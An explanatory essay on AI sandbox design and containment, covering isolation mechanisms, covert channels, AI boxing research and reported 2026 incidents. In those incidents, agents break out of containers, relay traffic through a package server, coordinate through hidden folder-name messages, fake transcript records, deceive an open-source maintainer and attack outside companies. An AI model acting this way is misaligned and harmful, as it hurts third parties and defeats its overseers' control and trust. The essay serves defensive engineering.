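# Containing capable AI systems beyond the design limits of their sandboxes

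## What a sandbox is and what it means to overload one

A sandbox for an AI system is a restricted computing environment, cut off from other systems, in which the AI system's code and tool calls run. Containment is the wider arrangement that keeps the AI system's effects inside an intended boundary. It consists of the sandbox, limits on network traffic, monitoring, and a way to shut the AI system down. A barrier is any single part of containment that the AI system would have to defeat or bypass to reach something it should not.

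The systems are mostly agents, which are language models connected to tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next step. The model itself usually runs on separate servers, so the sandbox contains what the model does to computers, and a communication link always connects the model to the sandbox.

Ordinary computer security mostly aims to keep intruders out, and an intruder must first find a way to run code on the target machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that developers give an agent this ability from the start, by design. The remaining question is whether the agent can reach anything outside the sandbox.

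### Why developers contain agents and still leave openings

During training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and receives a reward for success. Many tasks involve running commands that no person reads beforehand, and some of these commands will accidentally cause damage.

Developers also rely more on the sandbox during evaluations than in products, because they often switch off other safeguards on purpose when testing a model. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes one such evaluation, ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to know the most the model could do.

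Once a product is in use, an alternative to containment is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Training the model to behave well helps, but it did not prevent a failure in one internal exercise. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt that asked the agent, among routine setup steps, to send login credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 tries. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, the model's defences detected nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by blocking the outgoing request or by denying the agent access to the credentials.

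A coding agent sealed in completely would be of little use, because it could not read files, run programs or install software libraries. OpenAI's research environment gave agents a command shell, the Python language, a browser and a package installer, with the exact set varying by task. Anthropic runs code for its chat product in a temporary container on its own servers. It says this keeps both the potential damage and the agent's usefulness small, because the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot touch the user's own files. Each tool a developer adds is an opening in the sandbox's boundary, so the boundary's safety depends partly on that tool.

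### The isolation mechanisms, and what each still shares

Programs usually use a disk or network card by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a container, the host machine's kernel gives a group of programs its own view of the files, list of running processes and network interfaces, and hides the rest. Everything on the machine still shares that kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) observes, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Configuration matters as much, because a container with excess privileges, or with access to the service that manages containers, may provide almost no isolation.

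Containers are popular because they are fast and run almost any software. Marchand and colleagues report that much of the open-source agent world relies on them for that reason, while the largest providers typically use something stronger. For very short jobs, even a container is heavy. *Sandlock* (2026) compares a container's start-up machinery with a single Python call of 50 milliseconds, and aims for a start-up time under 10 milliseconds. Some developers skip the container and have the kernel restrict an ordinary process. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a sandbox for its coding agent and stresses that it must restrict both files and network, because a compromised agent could send out secret keys over an open network or modify unprotected files to escape the network restriction. Like a container, a sandbox of this kind shares the host kernel.

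A user-space kernel puts a second, smaller kernel between the agent and the real one. The best-known is the open-source project gVisor. Its *Security Model* explains that a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own code, so no call passes straight through to the host. The Sentry can make only a short list of host calls itself, and by default it may not open files or create network sockets. An attacker would therefore need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the small part of the host that the Sentry can reach. The sandbox still runs on the host kernel and the physical processor, though, and the processor's timing and caches can leak information between programs.

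How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation and a large one for programs that make many small system calls, although most of its measurements use the slowest available configuration. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer and sequential file reads took 20 to 40% longer. Nobody would notice these delays, because each answer from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Compatibility is a more annoying problem, because software that depends on an obscure kernel feature may not run.

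A virtual machine gives the agent its own operating system, including the kernel, running on hardware simulated by a program called the hypervisor. The guest and the host share the hypervisor, the code that imitates disks and network cards, and the processor. Virtual machines are probably stronger than the alternatives in most cases, but the gVisor project, which develops a competing sandbox, points out that code for imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call and can contain equally serious bugs.

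Virtual machines boot slowly and use more memory. Anthropic found less obvious problems when it put its desktop agent in one. Any failure at start-up made the whole product unusable until Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers also found that the virtual machine's isolation prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside it.

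A micro virtual machine simulates very little hardware, which leaves less code to attack. The usual example is Firecracker, presented by Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS lists its devices as a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resets, and gives a boot time under 125 milliseconds. The trade publication The Stack reported that the hypervisor interface, the monitor program and the few remaining devices are still open to attack, so escape is harder but not impossible. AWS's design had no graphics processors or other accelerators, so work that needs one has to run elsewhere.

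Kernels and hypervisors separate an agent from the machine underneath it, but they do little about the network, and an agent that can send traffic anywhere doesn't need to break out of a virtual machine. Sandboxes therefore use a network allowlist, in which a proxy outside the sandbox checks each outgoing connection against a list of permitted addresses and refuses the rest. This blocks useful sites that nobody thought to list, while the agent can still do anything the permitted sites allow. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent warns that the filter checks only the domain and doesn't inspect the rest of the traffic. The company now treats each allowlist entry as granting a capability, because it learned from an outside report that an attacker could get a user's files out through Anthropic's own interface, which the allowlist has to permit.

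Agents need to install software so often that sandboxes usually have a separate arrangement for it. A package mirror is an internal server that holds copies of public software libraries, and a package proxy fetches them on request. With either one, the agent connects to a server inside the organisation rather than to the public registry. But the server is itself a complicated program. If it can reach the internet, the agent has transitive access, meaning access gained through a permitted service that can itself reach further. If many sandboxes can write to it, the agents in them can leave messages for one another. Both mattered in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI used a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers) in a package server to reach the public internet.

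An offline environment has no network access, so developers load the files and libraries the agent needs in advance. The environment still shares the host machine and still has a channel that carries commands in and results out. Removing the network hardly affects speed, but it makes the agent less useful. When a task depends on a file that exists only online, the agent cannot complete it, and a persistent agent may start looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI recorded this in a training run in May 2026, when a spreadsheet task linked to documents the agent could not open.

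Physical disconnection, or air-gapping, is the strictest form of isolation, with no cable or radio link between the computer and any outside network. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers it less secure than it sounds. Developers tend to improvise connections when something breaks, and electronic components emit radio signals that a program can in principle modulate to send data. An air gap also does not stop a system from tampering with its own test results or with the hardware that the next test will use. It places a heavy burden on the people doing the work, who must carry everything in and out by hand.

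Few measurements exist for ranking these mechanisms by strength. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking, from containers as the weakest to virtual machines as the strongest, is based mainly on reasoning about how much code the sandbox shares with the host. Anthropic's operating experience suggests that this ranking may matter less than people assume. The hypervisors and gVisor the company uses have been dependable, and the part that failed was its own custom proxy.

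### Design basis, load and margin

The terms structural engineers use to describe what a structure must withstand apply fairly well to sandboxes. An engineer designing a large road sign on a steel post can't plan for every conceivable wind, so suppose she designs for gusts of up to 40 metres per second, with ice on the panel and no collisions. These conditions are the design basis. The load is the force that the wind exerts on the sign. If the post would actually start to bend at 50 metres per second, the margin is the difference between the load she specified and the load at that speed, when the post fails. Wind force grows with the square of speed, so a gust 25% faster than the specified one exerts about 56% more force (1.25² ≈ 1.56), and the margin looks larger when measured in force than in speed.

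A gust of 45 metres per second is a beyond-design-basis event, and the sign survives it because of the margin. A lorry hitting the post is also beyond the design basis, but the margin against wind does not help because a collision is a different kind of load, which the design calculation did not include.

For a sandbox, the load is the pressure that the contained system puts on the barriers. It depends on how skilled the system is, how many attempts it makes and how long they last, whether copies of it work together, and how much it stands to gain by getting out. A design basis might specify one agent, about as good as a competent human security tester, working for four hours with no contact with other agents and no particular reason to leave. Few developers seem to have written theirs down this explicitly. OpenAI's report comes close, though only after the fact. The company's controls addressed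 uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network, and they reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. More skill than the designers expected is a greater load of a kind they planned for. Agents that pass discoveries to each other, where the designers had assumed that each worked alone, are closer to a different kind of load.

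There is one large difference. Wind does not search for the weakest joint, and a capable agent can.

A sandbox and a road sign both face repeated stress, but an agent can probe, read the error message, and try somewhere else. Gusts of wind arrive without regard to where the sign's welds are bad, and one gust's failure has no effect on the next. Marchand and colleagues encountered this problem while building their escape benchmark, in which each task contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. During development, models escaped by four unintended routes, including default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine. Anthropic describes the same tendency in its own products, where more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

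Suppose that using route *i* out of a sandbox takes a level of skill *s*ᵢ. Against a system that searches thoroughly, the sandbox holds only if the system's skill is below the smallest *s*ᵢ, and strengthening the other routes adds nothing. The designers can calculate that minimum only over the routes they have listed, so the true minimum may be lower. This is a limiting case, because real agents fall well short of a thorough search and in most runs have no reason to look for a way out. More runs, longer runs and shared notes all bring agents closer to a thorough search. OpenAI makes the related point that agents can combine several small weaknesses into a path that no one would notice by assessing each weakness separately.

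### From the confinement problem to AI boxing

Computer scientists asked how to confine untrusted programs long before they worried about containing AI systems. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and asked how to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. It is easy to forbid the program to write files or send messages, but it could still encode the data in the bill for its services. It could also open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by checking when the file is locked, or vary how heavily it uses the processor so that a program running alongside it can decode the data from changes in the machine's speed.

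Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication at all. Such a channel is noisy, but noise only slows it down. If the receiver misreads 40% of the bits at random, the channel's capacity is 1 − H(0.4), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 0.03 bits per signal. At a hundred signals a second, sending a 256-bit secret key would still take only about a minute and a half.

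Total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, would be enough to confine it. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Half a century later, this is still the right test for a package server. For covert channels, he suggested that the operating system force the program's visible behaviour to match the customer's specification or, with less overhead, that the customer accept a leak of limited capacity. Steven Lipner replied in 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that closing covert channels completely seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

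Lampson's untrusted program does whatever its author wrote, whereas the literature on AI "boxing" considers a program that works out its own plan. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system roughly as able as a person at most intellectual tasks. Their example is a system trained to get a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which can set the score to its maximum. A clever enough system might find those bugs, then find others in the software that runs the game, and escape onto the host machine in pursuit of a higher score. They noted that a test of whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

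They wanted a container to do much more than block internet access. It should protect the logs from the system under test, keep simultaneous experiments from communicating, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, make runs repeatable, and shut the system down when it misbehaves, using tripwires that the system can neither remove nor inspect. They also asked that the container stay secure even if the system is "significantly more intelligent than anticipated", which in engineering terms means surviving beyond-design-basis loads. They sorted containment mechanisms into light, medium and heavy according to the burden on developers, and thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016.

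Researchers disagreed about how well containment could work. In a follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy reported that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined. They saw no reason to think any of them would hold against an intelligence above the human level. They still considered containment worth building as a temporary tool for studying systems that would eventually have to be made safe by other means. Yampolskiy's later survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is more pessimistic. It concludes that boxing is unlikely to succeed, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the containment problem is incomputable.

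That proof rules out only a procedure that can judge every possible program in advance without error. If you attach a harmful action to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm exactly when the original program finishes. A procedure that could always foresee harm could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that. A sandbox doesn't have to judge the program, because it restricts what the program can reach, and whether a particular sandbox does so depends on how it is built. The record of vulnerabilities seems a much better reason for pessimism than the theorem.

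For some years nobody could test any of these positions. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the field, argued that even the vocabulary was too undeveloped for practical use. Evidence from a working system came in 2024. Marchand and colleagues report that during a hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured container service on the host machine and used it to start new containers and read protected files.

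## How AI sandboxes failed in 2026

Between January and September 2026, AI agents being tested or trained crossed boundaries set by their developers in at least four episodes. In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The second involved faulty test environments at a contractor used by several developers. The third took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the fourth in an OpenAI training run in September. For each episode, an engineer would want to know where the boundary was supposed to be, what failed, which assumption was false, how far the agents got, and who established the facts.

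### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI meant each evaluation run to stay in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no contact with other runs. The containers could get software from an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. The design depended on the package server only supplying packages.

The server also stored what its users wrote to it and could fetch outside files for them. Many workloads logged in with the same credential, and the server did not hide one agent's activity from another.

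Agents found the storage first, and the earliest stray file that OpenAI has traced dates from 20 April. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. Within a day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential allowed this, so they exploited no vulnerability. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had learned, partly from each other's notes, how to make the server relay requests to the internet.

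In late June, agents in the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the server, and on 4 July the volume of their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

That failed repair is probably the most useful part of the record for a designer. OpenAI had fixed the flaws that agents had used, but many runs could still write to the same server, and the server still had wider network access than they did. Agents now wrote their messages in folder names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), this took only the permissions needed to install a package. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that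 evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research study the incident on OpenAI's premises for six days.

On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machine around them. One then tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. It went back to the package server, for which the controls had an exception, and got out through that.

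Once outside, agents collected Hugging Face users' login credentials that were exposed on the internet and used them to attack the machines that process datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of these production workers. They took full control of at least one production node, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They moved from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

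METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board, and those that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. But of 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, over 90% joined in.

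METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on what the agents were after. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the "flag", the secret string that proves a successful break-in. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

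The agents' collective behavior matters most for a design basis. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran, but is unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

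After 13 July, the agents were gone from Hugging Face but not from OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took control of their host machine through a publicly known flaw in its kernel. In a separate run the same day, agents from a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage, then took control of the cluster. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after an alert about this kind of activity.

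### Test environments that were online by mistake

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into another organisation's real systems.

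All of these incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The exercises were meant to stay within a simulated network, and the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. In fact the machines had a live internet connection, and the barrier Anthropic had assumed was there did not exist, so none was breached. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet path before the runs would have helped reveal this.

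In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain happened to match the name of the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which leaked credentials that gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

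Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found another set from runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. In its later assessment, Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents, across seven runs in total, and nothing else of similar severity.

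Irregular gave its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It normally checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to anyone, but in this case it missed an obscure real domain. The model's instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

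Other developers' models made the same mistake. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited the real website and had found and used credentials for operating it, again without a zero-day or a sophisticated escape. The Meta and Google cases are the least documented. Irregular doesn't name its customers, and writes only that the incident with the clashing name involved "a few" of them and that all disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue. If so, several developers shared one fault, and counting their cases as independent failures would exaggerate how much anyone has learned from them. Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its incidents arose in different scenarios.

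Accounts differ on why the sandbox had internet access, and the word "misconfiguration" makes the cause sound clearer than it is. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular calls the access unintentional but argues that some evaluations need it. The environment may have met the contractor's specification but not the developer's.

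### Internet access on purpose at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, and ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had disabled the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking.

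Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance narrowly prevented it.

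Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs, and 9 of those 43, about one in five, went out of bounds. This is not a reliable general rate, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-hosting site, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. Agents at OpenAI had used the package server to pass messages between runs in much the same way. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

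AISI maintains that no model escaped its sandbox, which is correct by its own definition because no agent tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. The false assumption was about what agents would do with a connection they were allowed to use. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look unsolvable, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

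### A name-lookup service in September

The last case was smaller. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the filtering of name lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped the run. The name-lookup service (DNS) turns a web address into the number that identifies a server. Most networked programs need it, so it is easy to leave reachable when blocking everything else. But a lookup service forwards queries it can't answer to servers elsewhere, and those queries can carry other information, much like the bill in Lampson's example, a legitimate message with room for something else.

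### Sorting the failures

These failures can be sorted by how they relate to the barrier's specification. The load may be greater than the designers specified. The barrier may fall short of its specification and let an ordinary load through. Or the specification may permit a service without listing everything the service can do.

| Case | Load above specification | Barrier built below specification | Permitted service with an unspecified function |
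|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents found unknown flaws and pooled their discoveries | Host kernel had a publicly known flaw | Package server stored messages and relayed requests |
| Irregular's test environments | Little sign of it in the techniques used | Live internet connection where the prompt promised none | None reported |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Agents deceived real people, which AISI had not expected | None reported | Internet access meant for downloading tools |
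| OpenAI, 20 September | Unclear | Possibly the filter | Name lookups gave a way out |

Only the Irregular cases fit neatly into one column. In OpenAI's case, the package server looks like a more important cause than the agents' skill and coordination, which OpenAI's report emphasizes, although the agents did find several previously unknown flaws. On 9 July, an agent with full control of its virtual machine could not get out until it used the server, and the agents could coordinate only because the server stored their messages. Without that function, OpenAI would have faced many separate agents, which is roughly what it had planned for. An unspecified function can therefore increase the load on a sandbox as well as provide a way out.

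AISI's case can be classed as a problem of either load or specification. AISI stresses that the models had changed while the set-up stayed the same, which makes it a matter of load. But "internet access for downloading tools" describes only the connection's purpose, and the connection could carry any traffic. A specification that also listed what the connection could do would have raised the question of attacks on outsiders even with weaker models.

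Sorting these failures matters because they need different fixes. A single test connection from inside Irregular's environment would have exposed the fault before any model ran. The same test at OpenAI would have shown that direct internet access was blocked, as intended, but would have revealed nothing about folder names. A stronger container would not have helped in either case.

### Model failure or misconfiguration?

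In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. The models had a false instruction, an open connection and a hacking task. The most recent of the three models had stopped by itself. Irregular likewise saw nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it.

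Some outsiders also mainly blamed the test environment. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed even the later, longer list of incidents to a misconfiguration rather than to a model deciding to break out.

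The security writer Bruce Schneier, by contrast, blamed the models for the AISI case. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI accepted a similar description of its own incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It is hard to attribute that incident to honest confusion, because METR found that some agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway.

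In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models in its own cases believed, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI run, individually and without context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion from the output of only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also altered the evidence and replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger signs of a real internet, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in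 about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its attempt to publish there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

These replays also weaken two of the more hopeful points from July. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most replays, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic had also suggested that a prompt with a clear scope might have prevented what happened. When it inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but this fell to 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the action. An instruction in the prompt seems to be weak protection in runs as long as these, which lasted between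 10 and 34 hours.

These findings call for caution because the replays begin partway through a run that has already gone wrong, another model simulates some of the outputs, and language models do much of the grading. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often than Mythos 5 once the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

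That last belief is compatible with the finding of misalignment. Either isolation or a model that stopped when the evidence pointed to a real target would have prevented the incidents. The dispute is mostly about which of these it was reasonable to rely on. The Irregular cases still count as barriers built below specification, regardless of why the model acted as it did. But if the specification also relied on the model to hold back, as AISI's effectively did, then a reckless model is also a load above specification. Closing the connection doesn't make the model less reckless, so the next barrier will face the same load.

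### How far to trust the record

Most of these facts come from the organisations that had the failures. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face independently found the hostname of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. METR's report is the main outside check, but OpenAI agreed its scope in advance and could redact non-public information. METR says it noted any omission that was important to its conclusions. The scope excluded how well the safeguards worked and how far the security compromise extended, so the account of which barriers failed at OpenAI, and why, comes mainly from OpenAI.

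METR also worked quickly given the amount of material. It had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since given METR wide access and an initial eight weeks to study Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI also intends to commission a METR review. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American.

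The transcripts may not be fully reliable. METR found that about 7% of those it examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes it caught were small tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

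The figures published so far are not enough to compute a useful failure rate. Anthropic's July figures amount to one bad run in about 23,500, and AISI's to one in 12. The gap is weak evidence about the models, because every AISI run had an open connection and Anthropic's July post doesn't give the number of its runs that did. An engineer would want the number of incidents per run with that fault present.

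Nearly all of the failures came to light only in retrospect. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until what had happened at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search for incidents, and the first search missed it. Developers that have not searched have nothing to report, and there is no estimate of how many cases the searches missed. AISI caught its incident within about three days, but only because an agent sent data through Tor, an anonymity network, and AISI's general security monitoring happened to flag it.

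## Specifying what a sandbox must withstand

The design basis for a sandbox states what the sandbox protects, which properties must always hold, and what loads the designers assume. It also lists everything else that must be true for the design to work. It can fit on a few pages. Its main use is to let someone later show that a specific line in it is false.

### What must stay true

It is easy to leave things off the list of what a sandbox must protect. For a test of hacking skill, the list should include the developer's own servers, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training), the logs, the other runs, and computers belonging to third parties. AISI's virtual machines protected its own systems but not the outsiders whom agents tried to deceive.

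The specification next lists its invariants, the properties that must hold whatever the agent does. A good one is that no path of any length leads from the sandbox to the internet. An engineer can check this on paper by drawing every program and service as a point, with an arrow from A to B wherever A can make B send or fetch something. The invariant holds if no chain of arrows leads from the sandbox to the internet. A firewall rule usually covers only one arrow. OpenAI's containers had no arrow to the internet, but they had one to the package server, which had one to the internet.

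The drawing also needs arrows for the connections that become usable only after someone takes over a service. In normal use a package server only hands out packages, but an agent with administrator rights over it can use any connection the machine has. The design therefore has to restrict what the server's machine can reach, as well as which requests the server accepts.

OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from both direct and transitive internet access. These workloads may still use a service that supplies cached web pages when a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. The ban for high-risk workloads therefore depends on the service keeping the two groups apart, and the design basis should list that separation as its own requirement.

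Other useful invariants are that no run can write anything another run can read, that no run can change its own logs, and that the staff on duty can stop every run within a stated number of minutes. Each is specific enough for a test to refute. "Agents use the internet only to download tools" is not an invariant, because it describes what the designers expect of the agents and nothing enforces it.

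### The assumption register

Every invariant rests on assumptions, and assumptions go out of date. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants* recommends that operators inspect and test a plant throughout its life to keep it consistent with the assumptions of its safety analysis. The equivalent for a sandbox is a table that gives each assumption an owner, a check, and a consequence if the check fails. The entries below are invented, with the 2026 incidents in mind.

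| Assumption | Owner | Check | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package server cannot open outside connections | Network team | Try to connect from the server itself, every hour | Stop every run that uses it |
| No run can see what another run has written | Package-server team | Leave markers in one run and look for them from another, after every update | Stop the runs and wipe the storage |
| The contractor's test environment is offline | Evaluation lead | Try to connect from inside it before any model runs | Do not start |
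| Every task has a solution that works in this environment | Task author | Run a reference solution | Remove the task or move it to a stronger sandbox |
| The model is no better at hacking than the one the designers planned for | Evaluation lead | Repeat the skill tests on each new version | Review the whole design basis |

The owner should be a named person with the authority to stop a run. At least two organisations were involved in Irregular's environments, and neither made sure that the environments were offline. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and a line like the last one would have required it to decide again.

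How often to check depends on how fast the system changes. A nuclear plant changes slowly, with extensive documentation. OpenAI observes that gaps in computing environments often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It recommends using AI agents to attack the invariants continuously. That seems right for any invariant a test can express, though it makes the sandbox's safety depend partly on how good the attacking agents are.

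The register's main weakness is that it contains only the assumptions somebody thought of. Wording them broadly helps a little. At OpenAI, if agents had been unable to write files after the July repair, "agents cannot leave files for each other" would have remained true, but they would still have communicated through folder names. "No run can see what another run has written" covers both files and folder names, provided that the check tests more than files.

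### Six kinds of load

A model's skill, the number and length of its attempts, coordination, incentive and switching off safeguards for a test all add to the load on a sandbox. A design basis should set a limit for each. For example, it might cover up to 50,000 runs of at most eight hours each, by a model no better at hacking than the last release, with no communication between runs, on tasks with known solutions, and with the product's safeguards on. OpenAI's July evaluation would have fallen outside at least three of these limits, because agents communicated, some tasks had no known solution, and the safeguards were off.

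What a sandbox must withstand depends partly on how long the model inside it can keep working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that was trying to improve the training of a small language model. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, and the sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models in the same position had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and submitted its results on GitHub.

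So the sandbox had seemed secure partly because no system had spent an hour trying to break out of it. A record without escapes depends on how much pressure systems put on the sandbox as well as on how strong it is, so the record is much weaker evidence of security once that pressure changes.

Instructions also become less effective over long runs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions after many steps, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. If a design basis counts a prompt instruction as a barrier at all, it should specify the run length after which the instruction no longer counts.

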